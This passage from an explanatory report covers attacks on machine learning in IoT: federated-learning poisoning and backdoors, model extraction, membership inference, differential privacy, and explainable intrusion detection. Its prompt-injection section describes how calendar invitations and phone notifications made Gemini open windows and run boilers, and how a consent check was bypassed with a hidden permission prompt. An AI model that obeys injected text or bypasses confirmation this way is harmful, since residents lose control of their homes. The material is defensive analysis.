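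Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) based *SAGE* on the observation that different defences work best against different attacks. SAGE has ten defences, including several forms of adversarial training and ways of cleaning inputs, and a separate model that chooses one for each input. They trained this selector on nine attacks at one strength and tested it on the same attacks at three other strengths. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught and gives each class of traffic equal weight.

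On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, SAGE averaged 85.0 out of 100, compared with 76.2 for the best single defence and 35.8 for no defence. On WUSTL-IIoT, which contains industrial traffic, SAGE averaged 61.4 and the best single defence averaged 59.5, but the single defence did better against five of the nine attacks. The paper's abstract reports a much larger average improvement of 201 per cent, probably because it averages ratios, which can be very large when the starting score is low. Against one attack on WUSTL-IIoT, for example, the score rose from 2.1 to 40.5, which is an improvement of 1,800 per cent but still a poor score.

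Results also varied greatly between datasets. Against CaFA, an attack designed to produce feasible records, SAGE scored 95.3 on UNSW-NB15 and 32.2 on WUSTL-IIoT, so a buyer could not predict one result from the other.

Chen and colleagues also designed tests that withheld up to three types of attack from the selector's training. These tests are harder than the one Gurung and colleagues used, but they do not cover adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew about SAGE could look for inputs that the selector sends to a weak defence, and neither changing an attack's strength nor withholding attack types from training tests for that.

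### From benchmarks to a live network

A benchmark score mostly shows whether a model can recognise more traffic from the network it trained on. Researchers usually split one recording into training and test data, so both parts come from the same devices, software and patterns of use. They may even share records, since 54.8 per cent of the rows in the popular CICIoT2023 dataset are duplicates. A live network gains new devices and receives software updates, and the resulting traffic can be as unlike the training data as the padded messages were.

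Another difference is that Ahsan and Liu sent their messages unencrypted, because encryption would have changed the features that the detectors needed. On a network that encrypts MQTT, a detector that reads the length of a topic or message from the packet would have to work without those features. That might cause the detector to fail as well as the attack.

Benchmark results are better evidence of a detector's weakness than of its safety. One harmless message that a broker accepts and a detector flags shows that the detector can be wrong. An altered row in a table of traffic data is weaker evidence, because the traffic it describes may be impossible or ineffective. A high score for a defence is weaker still, because it covers only the attacks that the defence's designers chose.

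A company can learn more by running a detector on its own network for several weeks and counting the alarms without acting on them. It can then send altered attack traffic through a separate copy of the network to check whether the detector catches it and whether the attack still causes damage. The vaccine warehouse can solve part of the problem more easily, because its gateway needs to contact only one cloud address. A firewall on a separate device that the intruder doesn't control could block all other addresses. This would stop an intruder from uploading camera footage to those addresses, even if the timing and size of the upload looked normal, but not from sending it through the company's own cloud account.

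## What can go wrong when devices share training or expose their models?

The warehouse's gateway uses its cloud account to help train a forecasting model shared by forty warehouses and to get predictions from it. An intruder who takes over the account can try to corrupt the model, which the other thirty-nine warehouses also depend on. The intruder may also be able to copy the model, or learn something about its training data, from its predictions alone.

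### One round of federated learning

Federated learning proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, a central server sends the current model to every client, which may be a single device or a whole site. Each client trains the model on its own data for a short time, which changes the parameters slightly, and sends back the changes as its update. The server combines the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round:

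new θ = θ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here uᵢ is the update from client i. The most common rule, federated averaging, gives more weight to clients with more data, but when all clients have the same amount, it is the plain average above. Suppose one parameter starts at 0.40 and two warehouses finish their training with 0.42 and 0.46. Their updates are +0.02 and +0.06, which average +0.04, so the parameter becomes 0.44.

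Sharing training can make a detector much better. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites with traffic from Edge-IIoTset, the industrial dataset in the false-alarm experiment. Detectors trained separately at each site had a macro-F1 score of 53.6 out of 100, while the shared detector scored 70.6. Most of the gain was on attacks that are rare at any single site. But because the server never receives the sites' traffic, it can't check whether an update came from honest training.

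### False data and false updates

An attacker can poison the shared model by giving a client false data, for example by warming the probe on rack 12 every weekend or changing the labels on stored records. The client's software then trains normally on the bad examples and produces an update that is wrong but no larger than usual.

An attacker who controls a device's software can skip the training and send any numbers as its update. Suppose nine devices send an update of +1 for some parameter and a tenth sends −19. The average is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, so one device has reversed the direction of the average update. Because the other nine updates total 9, the attacker can produce any average t by sending 10t − 9.

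The median is the middle value when the updates are sorted. With ten values, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which here are both +1, so it stays at +1 even if the attacker sends −1,900. Servers can also use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Another rule, Krum, keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, and multi-Krum averages several such updates.

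Aljumaily and colleagues tested both kinds of poisoning with two malicious sites out of ten. When those sites relabelled each type of traffic as another type, the detector trained with averaging still scored 67.3, about three points lower than without an attack. When they multiplied their honest updates by −4, the score fell to 9.1. If all ten honest updates would have been u, the eight honest sites contribute 8u and the two attackers contribute −8u, which cancel, so the model barely moves. The attackers needed to know only their own updates. Replacing averaging with the trimmed mean gave a score of 65.0, and replacing it with multi-Krum gave 68.6.

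False labels can do more damage than this. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) also used Edge-IIoTset. In its most severe label-flipping test, accuracy was 67.8 per cent with averaging and 82.4 per cent with Krum. The two experiments used different performance measures, so they don't establish how dangerous false labels are.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned model goes wrong only when its trigger is present. In the warehouse, the forecasting model might predict correctly every night except when one humidity sensor reads exactly 61.7 per cent.

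In the oilfield experiment, the two malicious sites put a trigger into half of their attack records and relabelled those records as normal. With averaging, the shared detector classified every attack that carried the trigger as normal. Its overall score fell only from 70.6 to 69.3, so an operator who tested it on ordinary traffic would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that detects GPS spoofing of drones, in which someone transmits fake satellite signals so that a drone miscalculates its position. Two of ten simulated drones trained the model to accept fake signals as genuine when one measure of signal quality had an ordinary-looking value, and tripled the size of their updates. These attackers fully controlled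 their own data and updates but could neither see the other drones' data and updates nor change the server's rule.

The table compares the two experiments. A dash means that the experiment did not report the figure.

| Rule for combining updates | Oilfield score after reversed updates | Oilfield attacks missed when the trigger is present | Fake GPS signals accepted when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
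| Averaging, no attack | 70.6 | – | 63.7% |
| Averaging | 9.1 | 100% | 87.8% |
| Median | – | – | 70.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 65.0 | 5% | 71.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 68.6 | 40% | 64.3% |

The 40 per cent figure for multi-Krum is an average across runs that differed sharply. The backdoor worked almost every time in about half of them and hardly ever in the rest. When the attackers tripled the size of their updates, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.4 per cent because the larger updates stood out.

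The drone detector was poor even before the attack. It accepted as genuine 63.7 per cent of the fake signals that carried the trigger, and its overall accuracy was 71 per cent on data where always answering "genuine" would be right about 60 per cent of the time. The attack also reduced the share of fake signals without the trigger that the detector caught, from 53 to 36 per cent. A check of overall accuracy would have missed this damage because that figure fell by less than two points.

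Some drone systems also let each client report its own accuracy and give more weight to clients that report higher accuracy. The attackers claimed 99 per cent, and the detector then accepted 94 per cent of the triggered fakes. Jedrzejczak and colleagues note that they would need a test with truthful reports to isolate the effect of the false ones.

Removing a malicious client may not remove the backdoor it planted in the shared model. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack called Chameleon, whose backdoor keeps working after the attackers stop taking part in training. A company that finds an intruder on one gateway may therefore have to restore an older version of the shared model as well as change the password.

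### When the median stops working

The median is only safe while most devices are honest. If four of the ten devices send −19, the median is still +1. If five do, it is −9, and if six do, it is −19. A trimmed mean can fail with fewer dishonest devices. If it drops the two highest and two lowest values and three devices send −19, one −19 remains alongside five honest values, and the result is about −2.3.

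The drone experiment showed the same effect when the researchers set multi-Krum to tolerate two attackers and then added more. With two attackers, the backdoor's success rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than for an honest model. It was 16 points higher with three and 28 points higher with four. Whoever sets up such a rule must guess the number of attackers in advance, which is difficult in IoT because a single factory password may open every gateway of the same make.

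Defences such as the median and Multi-Krum can also discard useful updates from honest clients whose data is unusual. Suppose two of the ten sites have experienced a particular attack and send +5 for a parameter that helps to recognise it, while the other eight send 0. The average is +1, but the median is 0, so a shared model that uses the median learns nothing from the two sites about that attack. Multi-Krum had a similar effect when Aljumaily and colleagues ran the oilfield tests without attackers to check for it. It accepted 94 per cent of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic and 41 per cent from the third with the least typical. It tended to exclude the sites with data on rare attacks.

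An attacker can also hide among honest updates when those updates vary. Suppose nine honest devices each send a different whole number from −3 to +5, so the median is +1. If an attacker's device also sends −3, its update looks the same as an honest one, but it lowers the median to +0.5. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

Jedrzejczak and colleagues developed a defence that tests how each client's model behaves. The server takes known fake signals, gives one feature an ordinary-looking value, and checks whether the model accepts many more of them than the other clients' models do. This method identified the attackers in every round when the drones had similar data, but in none when the share of fake signals in the drones' data ranged from 12 to 72 per cent, because the honest models also behaved very differently from each other. The median was also less effective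 with this more varied data, as the backdoor's advantage over an honest model grew from 6.5 to 10.5 points.

Clients that train decision trees can combine them by voting instead of averaging parameters. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three clients each trained 100 trees on a general network dataset, and one client reversed some of its labels without knowing anything about the others. The 200 trees from the honest clients outvoted the attacker's 100, and accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent. When the attacker reversed 60 per cent of its labels, its own trees were 84.3 per cent accurate, low enough for a server with test data to notice. That figure is puzzling, because randomly reversing more than half the labels should make the trees wrong most of the time. A client with a backdoor would pass such a test, because its model does well on ordinary data.

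*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports some of the best results for a defence. With half of the clients malicious, it raised accuracy on the class of traffic under attack from 1.5 to 99.5 per cent. But its auditing program trains on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and a real server wouldn't have examples of a new attack. Some of the curves that show it outperforming rival methods are also synthetic, based only on the rivals' published final accuracies.

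None of these figures is a safe estimate of how a defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Aljumaily and colleagues did test their own system against such an attacker, with three of ten sites malicious. Its best version scored 64.3, compared with 4.6 for averaging. Multi-Krum scored 69.3 in the same set of results, but the attackers had not tailored their updates to it. The attacks in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) were designed for individual defences, and they broke most of the seven tested with only one or two malicious clients out of 20. Those tests used small photographs, so the exact numbers may not apply to IoT traffic.

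### How an attacker copies a model

In extraction by queries, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records its outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that success depends heavily on which queries the attacker chooses and how many they can send. More detailed outputs reduce the number of queries needed. If a camera's model reports "person, 51 per cent" instead of just "person", the attacker also learns that the picture is close to the point where the answer would change.

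An attacker with physical access to a device may not need to query its model, because they can copy it exactly from unprotected memory. If the memory is locked, they may still learn about the model by measuring the device's power use or electromagnetic signals, which vary with the numbers it is processing. *Kraken* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on microcontrollers, graphics processors and reprogrammable chips.

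These measurements rarely yield a whole model. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), no earlier attack had recovered the parameters of every layer of a realistically complex trained model from an edge device. *Kraken* argues that an attacker often doesn't need every parameter. Still, a device maker with a limited budget should probably lock the memory before guarding against electromagnetic leaks.

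In federated learning, the server sends a participant the current model at the start of every round, so the participant doesn't have to extract it. An intruder on one warehouse's gateway therefore gets white-box access to the forecasting model that all forty warehouses use.

A copy makes evasion easier because someone designing a patterned jacket could calculate the copy's gradients, try thousands of designs in private and take only the best one to the loading bay. Even an imperfect copy can work. Huckelberry and colleagues used a substitute that agreed with an 8-bit model on only 82 to 84 per cent of predictions, yet it let them cut that model's accuracy by 47 points. Their explanation is that adversarial examples depend on the boundaries between a model's possible answers, which two models can share even when their parameters differ.

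### How outputs and updates reveal training data

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, works because models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones. Suppose a model that reads heart monitors is usually about 80 per cent confident in its readings for new patients, but 99 per cent confident in its reading of one man's recording. An attacker who already has that recording might conclude that the model trained on it.

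High confidence is only a hint, since some recordings are easy to classify whoever they come from. A malicious client in federated learning can get stronger evidence by poisoning the training to make the difference larger. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tested this with ten clients on Texas 100, a set of hospital records. With three malicious clients, the attack identified members with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for earlier methods. The trimmed mean gave no noticeable protection. The attack's accuracy fell as the number of clients grew, because each malicious update made up a smaller part of the total.

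The updates also reveal information to whoever runs the server. In the oilfield tests, an attacker who could read them estimated the mix of traffic types at each site, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix, where 1 would be perfect. The type most over-represented at a site was among the attacker's top three guesses 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. An operator might not want a contractor running the server to learn which attacks each site has suffered. Explanations of a model's answers can also leak information, and *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) advises treating them as sensitive.

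### What the defences cost

Query limits are easy to set up, but one strict enough to stop a thief may also block ordinary use. Suppose the warehouse requests a forecast for each of its 60 racks every five minutes. The limit would have to allow at least 17,280 queries a day. Huckelberry and colleagues trained their copy on answers to 50,000 pictures, and an attacker could collect that many answers in less than three days at that rate. Copying the forecasting model might take more queries or fewer, but the limit would have to be far stricter to make much difference. The cloud service could also withhold confidence scores. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that this makes extraction harder without ruling it out, and the night manager would no longer see how certain a forecast was. Limits in the cloud also don't apply to a camera that the attacker has bought.

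Protected hardware stores the model where other software on the device can't read it. The maker has to build it in, so it makes the device more expensive and doesn't help the probes already on the racks. It doesn't stop someone from extracting the model through queries, and may not stop them from measuring the chip's power use.

Such hardware can also support remote attestation, in which a device proves to the server which software it is running. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) tried this on three Raspberry Pi computers as part of a simulation with 100 clients. A Raspberry Pi is much more powerful than a battery-powered probe, so the experiment is more relevant to gateways. Attestation can expose altered training software, but it can't detect misleading sensor readings, such as those caused by someone holding a warm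 hand around the probe.

Encryption can hide individual updates from the server, but then the server can't compare them to find the malicious ones. Aljumaily and colleagues addressed this conflict by splitting each update between two servers, which test it together without either being able to read it. This used about 19 times as much communication as ordinary averaging. The total was only 1.7 megabytes per round for ten sites, but the model had only 2,319 parameters. If the two servers' operators cooperate, they can reconstruct every update. The test also failed to stop the quiet backdoor, which had a success rate of 100 per cent.

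Differential privacy is a guarantee that including or leaving out any one participant's data barely changes the probability of any result. More precisely, for every set of possible results,

P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by about 10 per cent, and at ε = 1 it can nearly triple. In federated learning, the server usually limits the size of each update and adds random noise to the total.

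Aljumaily and colleagues measured how different amounts of noise affected their detector. They also limited how much each parameter could change in a round, which helped against the backdoor.

| Noise level | ε after 30 rounds | Score without an attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or extra limits | – | 70.8 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 113 | 68.9 | 41% |
| 1 | 41 | 68.0 | 15% |
| 2 | 17 | 61.5 | 9% |

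At the highest noise level, the detector lost more than nine points. The privacy guarantee was still almost worthless, because with ε = 17 the probability of a result could change by a factor of about 24 million. The paper presents the noise as a practical defence against backdoors and does not claim that it provides meaningful privacy.

Differential privacy is difficult with only ten sites, because the noise must be large enough to hide one site's update, and the server then divides the total, including the noise, by the number of sites. With 1,000 sites and the same setting, the noise in the average would be 100 times smaller. A thermostat maker with thousands of devices in homes could therefore add much more noise than an oil company with ten wells for the same loss of accuracy.

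## What changes when a language model controls the devices?

An attacker may be able to misuse a language-model assistant just by writing something that it will read, without a password, a poisoned update or a copy of the model. This attack is called prompt injection. The warehouse's delivery note was an invented example, but researchers have used prompt injection to operate the windows, lights and boiler in a real home.

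### From a request to a command

Gemini, Google's assistant, uses a language model as an orchestrator. The model reads the user's request, plans the steps and hands each one to an agent, a component with its own tools. The Calendar agent can list, add and delete events, and the Google Home agent can operate lights, thermostats, locks and other devices. When a user asks to turn on the boiler, the model selects the Home agent and writes the command that the agent carries out.

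A question about the day's meetings follows the same path. The model calls the Calendar agent, which answers with the day's events, including their titles. That answer goes into the model's context, the text it uses to decide what to do next. The context also holds the developer's instructions and everything the user has said, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to this mixture. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can therefore add text to the context of a model that has permission to open a window. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the assistant, and the user brings in the attacker's text by asking an ordinary question.

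### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in the title of a meeting and sent the invitation to their own account. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into Gemini's context with the rest of the calendar. When the user then thanked Gemini, it called the Home agent. In separate tests, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows and switched on the lights.

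The attack used the delay until the user's next reply to get around a safeguard. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent and kept each agent's working context private, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent itself. But the Calendar agent's output still went to the orchestrator. The injected text contained an instruction for the orchestrator to wait for a common reply from the user before acting, so that the request would look like part of the conversation.

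The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. The victim's calendar also had to accept the invitation. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond, so the attack may work for a former colleague but not for a stranger.

The researchers list 14 scenarios in five classes: manipulating one conversation, corrupting the assistant's long-term memory, misusing the tools of the agent that read the text, calling a different agent, and launching another app on the phone. Besides the three involving home devices, the scenarios include deleting events, locating the user, sending out email subject lines, and starting a Zoom call that shows the user on video. The evidence is less direct for phishing and a self-spreading worm, which the paper presents as extensions of other demonstrations, and for the memory attack, which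 it takes from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The paper gives no success rates over repeated attempts.

### What the risk scores measure

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from car security that combines a threat's impact with its likelihood. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The table shows the scores that follow from their description of the invitation attack, and the scores they expect after a set of proposed defences.

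| Factor | Invitation attack | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Action needed from the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| Rating | Very likely | Unlikely |

Opening the windows was rated a critical risk. Privacy received the top rating because somebody could photograph the resident, while safety was rated only "severe" because a burglar might climb in. The boiler and the lights were high risks. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high or above, which is 71 per cent, although the paper gives 73.

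"Very likely" here means easy to do. None of the six factors measures how many people want to open a stranger's window or how often anyone has tried, so the scores don't predict how often incidents will happen.

The right-hand column is a judgement, because nobody attacked a system with those defences in place. It assumes that an attacker would need a cluster of processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. The result is also close to 1.2, where "unlikely" ends, so one extra point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely" and return the four critical threats to a high rating.

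### Google's changes and the second route

The researchers told Google about the attack in February 2025, about six months before they showed it at the Black Hat security conference. In a reply printed in the paper, Google lists defences including stricter handling of web links, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions, and user confirmation for risky operations such as device control. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations against these defences. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attack.

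Or Yair, one of the three, then tried messages instead of invitations. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), his account for his employer, the security company SafeBreach, begins with the assistant's ability to read out notifications on Android. Any app that can put a notification on the phone, such as WhatsApp, Slack or a text messaging app, can therefore supply text to the model.

Google's fix blocked the old technique. When Yair told the model to open a window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks", it refused every time. He concluded by trial and error that a check was comparing the user's reply with the assistant's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission. His new attack made the assistant ask for permission to open the window in a form the user would miss, either in a foreign language or in on-screen text that the assistant did not read aloud. The assistant then asked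 a harmless question in English, and when the user answered it, the check treated the answer as consent.

SafeBreach reports that this restored control of the windows, boiler and lights. It also saved false information in the assistant's long-term memory and scheduled an action to repeat every day, neither of which the 2025 team had managed. Yair reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

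The bypass is a rough test of the right-hand column in the table. SafeBreach's account mentions no cluster of processors and no inside knowledge of the safeguards. If equipment is scored 3 and knowledge 2, with the other scores unchanged, the average rises from 1.17 to 1.83, which is "likely" on the scale. Google's defences were not exactly the set the paper scored, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it suggests that the estimate overstated the difficulty for a determined researcher.

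### Fixing one route at a time

The fix for invitations stopped the first technique, but the second attack reached the same windows through a different kind of text, so the fix had left the common cause in place. SafeBreach argues that localised fixes will keep failing while one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text. The two demonstrations are a small sample, and they share a researcher.

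Google partly agrees. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" and moves on from. He describes "point fixes", changes to a central set of rules that Google can make faster than it can retrain a model. These are useful because, as with DJI's broker, a fix on the server reaches every household at once. As a long-term plan, though, they create more work for the defender than guarding the actions that could do serious harm. Each new app adds another source of text, while the list of such actions in a house is short and changes slowly. It makes sense to give those actions the strongest protection.

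### Comparing the remedies

Asking the user to confirm an action protects that action however the malicious text reached the model. Google already described this defense in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), with deleting a calendar event as the example. The notification attack shows that it can fail, because the user has to understand what they are approving, and in Yair's test the attacker controlled how the question appeared. A safer design would have the phone's own software, not the model, show a fixed question that names the device and the action.

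Confirming commands takes the user some time. Suppose a family gives 30 spoken commands a day, and two of them open a window or unlock a door. Confirming all 30 would be tiresome, and people may start to say yes without listening. Confirming only those two would be easier. Nassi and colleagues instead suggest requiring confirmation when outside text has influenced the operation, so a person who just asks for the window to open would notice no change. They also propose a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it leaves the user to catch the attack. Someone who is driving, for example, won't be watching the screen.

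Removing permissions is simpler and more certain. If the assistant can't reach the windows, no message can make it open them. But the household also loses the voice command, which may be why someone with limited mobility bought the system. A household can instead connect the lights but not the locks. Nassi and colleagues recommend that users cut permissions to the minimum, but they don't want to rely on this, because most people aren't security experts and the aim is to make the function safe to use.

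Separation is meant to keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. Gemini's private agent contexts were a form of separation, but they failed because the agent's answer included the event title. A stricter version could send the title straight to the screen or speech output and give the orchestrator only the time of the meeting. The assistant could not then do some useful things, such as turning up the heating because a message says that the guests are early. Several such designs exist, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites work on isolating agents from each other and on programmable limits to their privileges.

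A related idea from Nassi and colleagues is to run the conversation twice, once with the outside text and once without, and check with the user when the results differ. In the invitation attack, "thanks" would open a window only in the run with the outside text. This method roughly doubles the computation. It would also interrupt the user in the early-guests example, where the user wanted the outside text to change the result.

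Filters ask the least of the user, and Google credits one with stopping the notification attack. The programmer Simon Willison objects that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will search for the remaining one per cent. If an attacker had 100 independent attempts at such a filter, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

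Real attempts are not independent, and a wording that passes once may keep passing until somebody notices. A filter still stops people who copy a published attack, so "worthless" is too strong a word for one with other defences behind it. Filters also block harmless text by mistake. When Google searched the web for injected instructions, most of the matches were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. A filter tuned to catch everything might stop an assistant from reading out a security newsletter.

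Measured results are scarce. SecurityWeek reports tests on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced, in which attackers who adapted to the defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases, though this count doesn't show how large the increases were. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated by its own automated testing. Gavish says that such training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making routine use less efficient, but gives no figures for either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large public competition in which agents built on models from many families remained vulnerable. Its own 80 test cases cover office work, banking, travel and Slack, so even good results would need checking on an assistant that controls devices in a home.

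The remedies can be ranked by what an attacker must defeat, though this evidence does not support ranking them by the share of attacks they stop. If the model lacks permission to perform an action, injected text cannot make it perform that action. If the action requires confirmation through a fixed, plainly worded question outside the model, the attacker must fool the person answering it. To get past a filter, the attacker needs only a wording that the filter has not learned to recognise, so a filter is the weakest of the three as the only protection on a door lock.

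### Is the danger to an ordinary household small?

Many people in industry regard attacks on deployed AI systems as a low risk. Nassi and colleagues set out to change that view, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Both attacks on Gemini were research demonstrations, Google has blocked both, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the notification technique against real victims. Few homes have motorised windows, and a burglar would find it easier to break the glass than to learn the address, stand outside, and hope that the resident speaks to the assistant at the right time.

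A search for criminal use gives this view limited support. Google scanned several editions of an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, then had a model and human reviewers check the suspicious pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the number may have been very low to begin with. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found real cases on web pages. None of the attempts Google describes targeted household devices.

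But the scan could not have found an attack like the two on Gemini, because invitations and private messages are not on the public web. A victim might not report one either, because somebody who comes home to a running boiler will probably assume they left it on.

The average loss is likely to be tiny. As an invented example, if one household in 100,000 lost £5,000 to a burglary of this kind each year, the average annual loss would be 5 pence per household. But the average is a poor guide to who is at risk. Nassi and colleagues list a spouse, a boss and a former friend among the possible attackers. Such a person already knows the victim's address and habits, and the calendar may accept their invitations as coming from a known sender. They may also want to do things a burglar wouldn't, such as see who is in the room or frighten someone by switching the lights on at night. A person with a hostile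 former partner may therefore be in much more danger than the average household.

These attacks could also be scaled up, because sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort, and an attacker who only wants to turn on the boilers doesn't have to visit the houses. If 100,000 electric boilers of 3 kilowatts each started together, they would draw 300 megawatts, which would be a problem for the electricity grid even though each household would lose very little. But a mass mailing would give Google many copies of the text to detect, and a sudden surge would be hard to arrange because each boiler would start only when its user replied to the assistant.

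For most homes, the risk looks small at present, though the evidence covers private messages poorly. The risk depends a good deal on what the owner connects. If only lights are connected, the worst result is a nuisance and a slightly higher bill. Windows, locks, cameras and heating should either require a confirmation whose wording the assistant can't control or not be connected to the assistant at all.

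## How are explanations used to detect and stop attacks?

A resident asked to confirm a voice command can first read what it will do. An alarm from an intrusion detection system (IDS) often gives only a score, and somebody has to decide whether to block the traffic. An explanation can give the reason for the score, but it stops an attack only if a person or another program acts on it.

### How SHAP divides up a score

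SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its members. The members here are the input features, and the winnings are the rise in the alarm score. The share that feature i receives, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orders of the features in which the members of S come first and i comes next. The second bracket is the rise in the score when feature i is added to S.

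Suppose the warehouse's IDS examines two features of a flow, its packet rate and its destination port. The alarm score is 0.1 when the IDS knows neither, 0.5 with the packet rate alone, 0.2 with the port alone and 0.9 with both. Two features have two possible orders, so each weight is ½:

packet rate: ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.55

port: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. On their own, the features raise the score by 0.4 and 0.1. The other 0.3 appears when a high packet rate and an unusual port occur together, and the formula splits it equally between the two features.

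A neural network can't run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background sample of traffic and averages the results. The starting score of 0.1 is the average for that sample, and a different sample could produce a different explanation. The number of groups doubles with each added feature, reaching about 550 billion for a flow with 39 features, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the sum.

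### How LIME fits a simple model

LIME measures how the score changes close to one input. It makes many altered copies of the flow, some with a slightly higher packet rate and some with a different port, and runs the detector on each. It then gives the closest copies the most weight and fits a linear model to the scores. Wei, Li and colleagues, in *XNIDS*, write this fit as a choice of coefficients β that minimises

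Σₖ πₖ (yₖ − β · xₖ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where xₖ is an altered copy, yₖ the detector's score for it and πₖ its weight. The second term penalises large coefficients and reduces many of them to zero, which leaves the analyst with a short list of features. The coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.004 for packet rate, for example, means that another 10 packets a second would raise the score by about 0.04.

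SHAP and LIME can score the same feature differently and both be correct. Suppose a detector flags every flow above 100 packets a second, and one flow has 150. If the altered copies LIME makes of that flow all have between 140 and 160, the detector flags every copy, and LIME gives packet rate a coefficient of zero. SHAP gives packet rate a high value because most flows in its background sample are below 100. An analyst who wants to know why the detector flagged the flow needs the SHAP value, while the LIME coefficient shows that the detector would still have flagged a slightly slower flow.

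Wei and colleagues point out that both methods treat features as if they could vary independently. An altered copy may therefore describe an impossible packet, such as one with a TCP flag but no TCP. This is one of several reasons an explanation can be unreliable.

### Detectors that are readable by design

SHAP and LIME explain a model's decision from the outside, after the model has made it. A short list of rules needs no separate explanation, because an operator can read the rule that raised the alarm. Simple rules are often criticised for missing too many attacks. In *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021), a small set of rules classified 98 per cent of its training data correctly but only about 80 per cent of the test data.

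*IDSForge* (2026) uses a neural network to write detection rules rather than to decide whether traffic is an attack. The network learns only from harmless flows and produces upper and lower limits for selected features, with a separate set of rules for each destination server. A compiler then simplifies the limits and translates them into the format that ordinary intrusion detection software uses. If false alarms become too frequent, the system retrains on them and generates new rules.

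This design would suit the vaccine warehouse, because the gateway there normally contacts one cloud address. A rule might allow flows of up to 1 second and 2,000 bytes, and an alarm would show which limit the camera upload broke. The rule is both the detector and the explanation, so nobody can remove the explanation to test what it contributes. An intruder who kept the stolen footage within the limits would still avoid triggering the alarm.

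### Helping an analyst check an alarm

Researchers use explanations of a separate detector in four ways. Analysts can use them to check alarms, and developers can use them to look for features that the detector shouldn't rely on. A second detector can search the explanations for signs of tampering, and a program can turn them into rules that block traffic.

The most direct use of explanations is to check alarms. The 2021 framework showed LIME's results to the analyst, with features that pointed to an attack in orange and those that pointed to normal traffic in blue. It also showed similar connections from the training data. In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) aim for explanations that match what analysts already know about attacks.

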